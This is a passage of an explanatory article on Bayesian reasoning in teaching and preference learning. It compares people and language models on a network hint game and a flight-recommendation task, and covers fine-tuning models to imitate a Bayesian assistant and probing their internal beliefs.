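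Harootonian and colleagues also included two weaker Bayesian teachers. One infers that the learner knows the links it used, but doesn't consider whether the learner would have chosen differently had it known more. In this network, that teacher values A–Y, Top–B and B–Z equally, at 1.125 points each, so the reason to prefer A–Y comes entirely from what the learner failed to do. The other teacher ignores the route, so it would give every learner the same hint.

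Real teachers don't always choose the link with the highest value, so each strategy turns its values into probabilities:

$$P(x)=\frac{e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_{x'}e^{\beta U(x')}}$$

The constant β sets how reliably the teacher follows the strategy. When β is 0, the teacher chooses at random. The Bayesian teacher above reveals A–Y 54% of the time when β is 1 and 91% of the time when β is 3.

### How people taught

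The human study is *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* accepted in July 2026, according to the research group behind it (Niv Lab, 2026). In the first of its three experiments, some people's hints fitted the Bayesian strategy, which involves mentalizing, or reasoning about what is in someone else's mind. Other people's hints fitted the less demanding heuristics. Their teaching scores also formed two clusters, with the mentalizers in the higher one.

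*Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching*, an earlier report by Harootonian, Niv and colleagues (2024), also found that the most effective teachers inferred what the learner knew, but it described teachers as blending inference with general rules. Assigning each person the single best-fitting strategy could hide such a blend, so the two clusters don't show that people come in two types.

The other two experiments showed that people can move between strategies. The reward heuristic picked the same link as the Bayesian teacher in some practice networks and a much worse one in others. People who practised where the heuristic worked relied on it more, and then taught worse on a final set of networks where it misled them. Participants weren't told how their learners had done, but they may have noticed from the networks themselves that the link with the big numbers often wouldn't help.

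People also taught better when, before each hint, they marked three links that the learner might not know, and the improvement lasted after this step was removed. When they instead marked three links next to the largest numbers, their hints moved towards the reward heuristic. With either step, it no longer mattered which practice networks people had seen.

The researchers' explanation is that people avoid the effort of inferring a learner's knowledge when a simple rule seems good enough. This agrees with the belief-neglect results, in which people considered another person's beliefs only after practising on a task that required it.

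### Twelve language models

*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, April 2026) reported the same experiments on 12 language models. Seven were from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-3.5, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini), and the others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Next. All date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind current models.

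The models read each network as a list of links and point values and gave their hints as text. Each simulated teacher was one run through 40 rounds, which covered 20 networks and their mirror images. Most models supplied 30 to 40 simulated teachers. A hint's teaching score was its value according to the Bayesian teacher, divided by the value of the best possible hint. In the made-up network, A–Y scores 1, and B–Z and Top–B each score 2/3.

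To find each teacher's strategy, the researchers compared the candidates by the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

$$\text{BIC}=k\ln n-2\ln L$$

*L* is the probability that the strategy gives to all the teacher's choices together, *n* is the number of choices, and *k* is the number of constants fitted to them, such as β. A lower BIC is better. If a strategy with one fitted constant gives each of 40 choices a probability of 50%, its BIC is about 59. If it gives each choice 20%, its BIC is about 132. Random guessing among 17 links, as in the instructions' example network, has a BIC of about 227. The first term penalises flexible strategies, which can fit almost anything. Each extra constant adds 3.7 to the BIC here.

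The Bayesian teacher strategy fitted most of the models best. Heuristics and puzzle-solving fitted the models much less often than they fitted people. The clearest exceptions were o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose runs were divided among several strategies, as people were.

Most models also taught well, scoring close to the Bayesian teacher and in the range of the better human teachers. The scores for o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied more from run to run. GPT-4o came closest to people in both average score and spread, but four other models used a mix of strategies more like people's.

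High scores and good Bayesian fits are not independent evidence, because both use the Bayesian teacher's values. The division of runs among strategies also means something different for models than for people, because one model's runs don't come from different teachers. Eight of the 12 models ran at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. Their runs differed mainly in the order of the networks, so mixed results from one of these models may reflect sensitivity to what it has just seen.

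Most models tended to do poorly on the same networks as people. Across the 20 networks, the correlation between model and human scores was between 0.76 and 0.89 for seven models and around 0.5 for two more. It was not significant for GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. These correlations are only weak evidence that models and people use the same method, because some networks have several hints that are nearly as good as the best one, and any sensible teacher would score well on those.

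### Asking the models to consider the learner

The researchers then repeated the experiment with the extra steps. Each simulated teacher had 15 practice rounds followed by 5 test rounds. In the test rounds, the reward heuristic was misleading and no extra step was required. Before giving each practice hint, some models had to name three links that the learner probably didn't know. Their instructions explained that a learner who had known a better link would have used it.

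The models did this step correctly, tending to name the links that were also most likely to be missing according to the Bayesian teacher. But their hints didn't reliably improve, and several models taught worse in the test rounds than they did without any extra step. The drop was largest after the step about large numbers. Some models already taught worse during practice, when the hint came straight after the extra step. The Bayesian strategy still fitted the models better than the reward heuristic did, though for some models the difference shrank after the step about large numbers.

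Models that already score near the maximum have little room to improve, but this doesn't explain why some got worse. Harootonian and colleagues suggest that the models treated the extra step as a separate task and didn't use the result when choosing a hint. The models may instead have used the result too literally, since the link the learner is least likely to know isn't always the one most worth revealing. For example, if Y were worth 2 points instead of 4, the learner would still certainly not know A–Y, but revealing it would add only 1 point, while revealing Top–B or B–Z would still add 2. People improved with the same extra step, however, so they didn't make this mistake often.

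The researchers also suggest that models might use inference more consistently than people because models may not face anything like the effort that makes people prefer simple rules. If so, limiting how much text a model can generate before it answers might push it towards simple rules too. The researchers haven't tested this.

### What a good fit can show

*The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching*, by Lomas, Psychogiou and colleagues (2026), criticises explanations of teaching that confuse its function, helping others learn, with how the teacher does it. Comparatively simple mechanisms can also produce teaching. BIC compares strategies only by the choices they predict, so it can't distinguish between two mechanisms that lead to the same hints. Harootonian and colleagues say that a language model could have learned to map routes and points directly to good hints, without representing what the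 learner knows. This would be amortized inference, or perhaps just a very good heuristic.

The result also depends on which rivals the Bayesian teacher is compared with. None of the heuristics or puzzle-solving strategies uses the learner's route, so any teacher that uses it sensibly is likely to resemble the Bayesian teacher more than it resembles the rivals, even if it follows a simple rule.

One such rule is to work back from the end of the route to the first place where the learner could have gone to a circle worth more, and reveal that link. In the made-up network, the rule picks A–Y, just as the Bayesian teacher does. It also gives a correct hint in all four worked examples of good advice in the models' instructions, so a model could have learned it from those examples alone. The rule may not work as well on the harder networks, but the study didn't include it as a candidate, so we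 don't know how many of the "Bayesian" models it would fit better than the Bayesian teacher does.

Small changes to the network would make the rule and the Bayesian teacher choose different links. If Y is worth 2 points, the rule still selects A–Y, while the Bayesian teacher switches to one of the links on the route to Z. Changing the base rate would also separate them. With Y back at 4 points, suppose the teacher learns that 90% of learners know the link from the top to B. This learner then has an 82% chance of knowing it, even though it didn't go that way. Revealing B–Z becomes worth 4.9 points, compared with 3 for A–Y, but the rule still selects A–Y. The published comparison treated every set of links as equally likely throughout.

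There is also no evidence about how the language models chose their hints. The researchers took the last pair of coordinates in each reply as the hint and didn't analyse any reasoning before it. Such reasoning could show whether a model at least mentions what the learner is missing, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it produced its answer.

There is some evidence of this kind for people. In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs*, Vélez, Chen and colleagues scanned the brains of 28 people as they chose examples to teach learners how to answer abstract multiple-choice questions. Brain regions that people use to think about other minds represented what the learners believed. But choosing examples is a different task from the network game, and we can't determine from the scans which players of that game were inferring what the learner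 knew.

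## Learning a traveller's preferences from repeated choices

In the teaching game, every learner was new and the teacher never found out whether a hint had worked. By contrast, each booking gives a travel agent more evidence of what a regular customer likes. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025) built a task of this kind in which Bayes' rule gives an exact answer after every booking. They compared that answer with what people and language models did, then trained some of the models to come closer to it.

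### The flight game

The traveller is a program with fixed preferences that the assistant never sees. In each of five rounds, the assistant is shown three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, then learns which one the traveller preferred.

A taste consists of four weights, one for each feature, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A price weight of −1 means a strong preference for cheap flights, and 0 means the traveller doesn't care about price. Leaving out the traveller who cares about nothing, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible tastes. Each feature of a flight *f* is a number from 0 to 1. The traveller with taste θ gives each flight a score, called its utility, and picks the highest:

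$$U(f,\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\theta_k f_k$$

The ideal assistant starts with all 624 tastes equally likely. When the traveller chooses flight *c* from a set *O*, it updates by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta\mid c,O)\propto P(c\mid\theta,O)\times P(\theta)$$

The likelihood is 1 if a traveller with taste θ would choose *c* and 0 otherwise. The assistant therefore rules out every taste that doesn't fit the choice, and the remaining tastes stay equally likely. It then recommends the flight with the highest expected utility, meaning the highest average score over the remaining tastes. Because each score is a simple sum, this is the same as scoring the flights with the average taste.

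Suppose there are only two kinds of traveller. A thrifty traveller has a price weight of −1, a hurried one has a duration weight of −1, and all other weights are 0.

| Round | Flight | Price | Duration | Thrifty score | Hurried score | Expected utility at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | **−0.25** |
| 1 | B | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.55 |
| 1 | C | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.85 |
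| 2 | D | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.50 |
| 2 | E | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.50 |
| 2 | F | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | **−0.30** |

In round 1 the assistant recommends A. Both travellers would choose A, so the assistant is right but learns nothing, and the odds stay even. In round 2 it recommends F, and the traveller chooses D. A hurried traveller would never do that, so the probability of "thrifty" becomes

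$$\frac{1\times 0.5}{1\times 0.5+0\times 0.5}=1$$

and from then on the assistant recommends the cheapest flight.

Recommending F was certain to count as a mistake, since neither traveller likes F best, while guessing D or E would have been right half the time. Qiu and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their case when they call the ideal assistant's accuracy the best that any system could achieve. But F is still the sensible recommendation. Either traveller values it only 0.2 less than their favourite, while a wrong guess between D and E would give them an option they value 0.8 less.

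### People and untrained models

After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Accuracy | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
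| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far behind current ones. The comparison with people is rough because the 720 participants met only 48 of the 624 travellers, and their figures come from recommendations they made during the game.

People learned something, but much less than the evidence allowed. When the evidence was limited, they tended to use a simple rule such as choosing the cheapest flight. For example, one traveller mainly wanted to leave early, but most participants still recommended the cheapest flight in two of three sets.

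Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes a similar tendency in untrained models, which often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. Before any booking, Gemini 1.5 Pro expected travellers to like cheap, short and early flights. Gemma 2 9B did worse the further a traveller's tastes were from its initial expectations. In the lawyer–engineer study, people neglected what they knew about the group when they were given a description of one man. The models instead kept a general expectation about travellers, and the individual's choices hardly changed it.

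Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights. The untrained models predicted these choices well from the start but didn't improve over the rounds, so a good score with real customers doesn't show that an assistant is learning about them. With simulated travellers, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy was 37% when they had the full range of tastes and about 60% when they had only the tastes that the 500 people reported. The 37% score therefore exaggerates how badly the model would serve real customers.

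It is also unclear whether inference was the models' main difficulty. Step-by-step reasoning, 30 rounds instead of five, and flights described in numbers did not help Gemma 2 9B. Giving it the ideal assistant's beliefs about the traveller didn't help either, leaving its accuracy at 38%. Gemma had learned a little about the traveller but used it poorly when choosing flights. When the researchers asked it to rate the traveller's preferences on a scale and had a program choose flights from those ratings, accuracy was 48%.

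### Training on guesses instead of answers

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models further on 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each taste. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. In the other, the ideal assistant made the recommendations, with many mistakes in the early rounds because it didn't know the traveller yet. The table gives each model's accuracy after five rounds, first untrained, then trained on the correct answers ("answer-taught"), then trained on the ideal assistant's guesses ("guess-taught").

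| Model | Flights | Hotels | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 61%, **76%** | 37%, 53%, **66%** | 54%, 61%, **73%** |
| Llama 3 8B | 38%, 62%, **75%** | 41%, 56%, **65%** | 59%, 63%, **70%** |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 53%, **68%** | 36%, 48%, **59%** | 43%, 66%, **69%** |

Imitating mistakes works better than imitating correct answers, and the second round of the example suggests why. The correct answer there is D for half the travellers and E for the other half, although the conversation up to that point is identical. A model that learns from correct answers sees contradictory examples, because the answers depend on something it can't see. The ideal assistant recommends F every time, based only on what is in the conversation.

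In theory, the contradictions should average out. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) shows that a model trained on correct answers, with unlimited data and capacity, learns to give each answer its exact Bayesian probability. A few thousand conversations fall short of that, but Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they trained on more examples, so a shortage of data may not be the whole explanation.

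They did rule out two other explanations. The first was that any mistakes would help by keeping the model from memorising. But Gemma reached only 45% when trained on conversations in which the assistant gave the correct answer 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. The second was that the model benefited from learning that all tastes were equally common, which was true of the test. But a Gemma trained to imitate an assistant whose expectations about tastes were the opposite of Gemma's own still reached 66%.

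The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with features such as distance from the centre. The shopping task is less similar because it uses real products with long descriptions, and a customer might want a black, machine-washable shirt. These models had no training on hotels or products, so their gains there come from what they learned about flights. Models trained directly on shopping did better still, at 81–84%. For Qwen, the results of the two kinds of teaching did not differ significantly in shopping.

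With the 500 real travellers, the guess-taught models did better than the ideal assistant they had imitated. People's choices matched their own stated preferences only 60% of the time, but the ideal assistant's likelihoods allow no mistakes. If the thrifty traveller in the example had picked E by mistake, the assistant would have become certain that they were hurried, and no later choice could have changed this. A Bayesian assistant whose likelihoods allowed for an occasional odd choice would have recovered, so the fault is in the likelihoods rather than in Bayes' rule.

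### Does the trained model act on a belief?

A guess-taught model might work out what the traveller likes and choose accordingly, or it might have learned to go directly from conversations to flights, as in amortized inference, without representing the traveller's tastes. To find out, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined the same models in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (October 2026). They asked whether a model's recommendations match the ideal assistant's, whether its internal activity contains the right beliefs, whether it uses those beliefs, and whether it chooses by expected utility based on them. Most of the results below are for Gemma.

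The guess-taught model gave the same recommendation as the ideal assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the answer-taught model. The guess-taught model's mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the ideal assistant, it gave the ideal assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%. For the answer-taught model, these figures were 48% and 26%.

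Tsvilodub and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the ideal assistant's beliefs from each model's internal activity. The classifiers worked from about the middle layers of both trained models, and better for the one taught with guesses. They hardly worked at all for the untrained model.

A model may not use a belief that can be read from its activity, so the researchers tested this by replacing the belief. They averaged the network's activity over the 500 conversations that gave the ideal assistant the strongest belief of one kind, such as a liking for short flights, and blended this average into the activity during other conversations. If the model uses its belief, its recommendation should change exactly when the ideal assistant's would after the same swap. The score was the average of the success rates on conversations where the recommendation should change and where it should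 stay the same, so a model that never changes its recommendation gets 50%. The guess-taught model scored 77% and the answer-taught model 52%. A random pattern of the same strength had almost no effect. In the upper layers, the researchers could still read the belief, but replacing it there had no effect.

The phrase "as Bayesian as their beliefs allow" comes from a further test, in which Tsvilodub and colleagues fed the beliefs they had read from each model into the ideal assistant's expected-utility rule. With the guess-taught model's beliefs, the rule agreed with the ideal assistant 86% of the time, barely more than the model's own 84%. A better way of choosing would therefore barely help this model, and most of its disagreement with the ideal assistant comes from its beliefs being somewhat off. With the answer-taught model's beliefs, the rule agreed 78% of the time, compared with the model's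 own 69%, so that model had information about the traveller that it didn't use.

This is close to the amount test, except that the judge's numbers come from inside the network instead of a questionnaire. It has a similar weakness, because the result depends on how well these numbers are measured. The simple classifiers can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, so the beliefs might allow more than 86%.

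The guess-taught model probably forms its "belief" about the traveller's tastes mostly afresh each time it answers, rather than revising a running estimate after every round. The ideal assistant gets the same answer whether it updates round by round or combines all the evidence at the end. The researchers blocked connections in the network so that information could flow in only one of these ways. The model's agreement with the ideal assistant fell from 84% to 68% when it could only combine the evidence at the end, and to 56% when it could only update round by round. Because agreement fell in both cases, neither method describes the model fully.

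The results are weaker for the other two models. Replacing the belief had some effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen. In the original experiments, teaching raised Qwen's accuracy from 37% to 68%, but the accuracy of flights chosen from its stated ratings of the traveller's preferences rose only from 34% to 36%. Qwen may be closer to copying the ideal assistant's choices than to acting on a belief.

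Recommendations alone couldn't have shown any of this. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) illustrates the general point with two imaginary systems that report the same probabilities whatever the evidence. One uses its probability to classify new items and the other ignores it, so the reported probabilities don't determine how a system will use them. The answer-taught Gemma is a milder real case. An engineer who saw only its 69% wouldn't know whether to improve what it infers about travellers or how it chooses flights, and the internal tests suggest that both need work.

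### Writing the belief down

Imitating choices was enough for the flight task but not for a harder one. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (November 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program that also chooses its own questions. In one of their three tasks, a simulated user has hidden weights for eight features of films. The program asks the user to compare ten pairs of films, each time picking the pair whose answer should be most informative, and then recommends one of 40 other films.

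The untrained model picked the user's favourite 3% of the time, about the same as chance. A model that imitated only the program's questions and recommendations managed 8.5%. A third version also learned to write down the program's current estimate of the eight weights and, before recommending, a score for each of the 40 films. It reached 34.5%, not far below the program's 41%.

Li and colleagues traced the failure of the 8.5% model by replacing parts of its work. Giving it the program's questions made almost no difference. When the model kept its own questions but a Bayesian calculation made the recommendation, much of the lost accuracy came back. So the model asked useful questions but couldn't turn the answers into a decision. Writing down the belief barely helped in another task, working out hidden electronic circuits, where each answer directly filled in part of the solution.

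A better Bayesian teacher didn't always produce a better student. On the circuits, a student taught by a program that did exact inference solved 84% of cases, while one taught by a program that did approximate inference solved 93%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gap could be partly due to chance.

Students trained on two of the three tasks did no better than the untrained model on the third. Training did transfer from flights to shopping, but those tasks both involve learning someone's tastes from their choices, and the three tasks here have much less in common. The transferable skill may be a method for learning preferences rather than a general ability to apply Bayes' rule.

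### Exact inference in small networks

The clearest evidence that networks can do Bayesian inference comes from much simpler problems. Agarwal and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tasks whose exact answer is known. In one task, a secret code pairs each of 20 symbols with a different one of 20 others. The network is given some of the pairs and predicts the partner of another symbol. After 16 pairs, four possible partners are left, and each should get a probability of 25%. The network was trained on only 100,000 of the more than 2 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, so it can't have memorised them all.

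The networks' uncertainty matched the exact answer to within about a thousandth of a bit, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. They did equally well on a task that required tracking a changing hidden state from noisy signals. Simpler networks of similar size, without the attention mechanism that lets transformers look back at earlier items, were far less accurate.

High accuracy on the code task doesn't show that a network considers possible codes, because it can solve the task by noting which symbols have already appeared and dividing the probability equally among the rest. The hidden-state task has no such shortcut, and there is evidence that networks represent the probabilities of hidden states in tasks like it. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports on a network trained only to predict the next symbol produced by a hidden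 process. The correct probabilities of the hidden states could still be read from its internal activity, arranged in the intricate pattern that theory predicts.

These results answer one objection to the idea that language models make inferences about people, which is that a program trained to predict the next word can only match patterns. Prediction training can produce something very close to exact inference, though that doesn't mean it has done so in any particular language model. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to what the network outputs, on problems where it can take in the evidence one item at a time. Their networks were also trained on a single type of problem, with possibilities drawn from one fixed distribution. Gemma 2 9B has more than 3,000 times as many parameters, but it scored only 37% on the flight task before it was trained for that task.

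Large language models also fail some checks that an exact Bayesian predictor would pass. *Everything Is Prediction* notes that reordering the examples in a prompt changes the prediction even when their order carries no information. But shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to how often the guess-taught Gemma agreed with the ideal assistant, which is some evidence that the training brought it closer to inference, at least for flights.

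Even exact inference from text might give the wrong answer about people. Wu points out that a model trained only on text learns how often writers report things, which can differ from how often they happen. A model that predicted text perfectly would match how often writers describe librarians as shy, but it could still be wrong about how many librarians are shy. With flights, the expectations models had picked up from text were mostly right, since most of the 500 travellers did prefer cheap flights. If the writers had been wrong about travellers, more of the same text would not have corrected the models.
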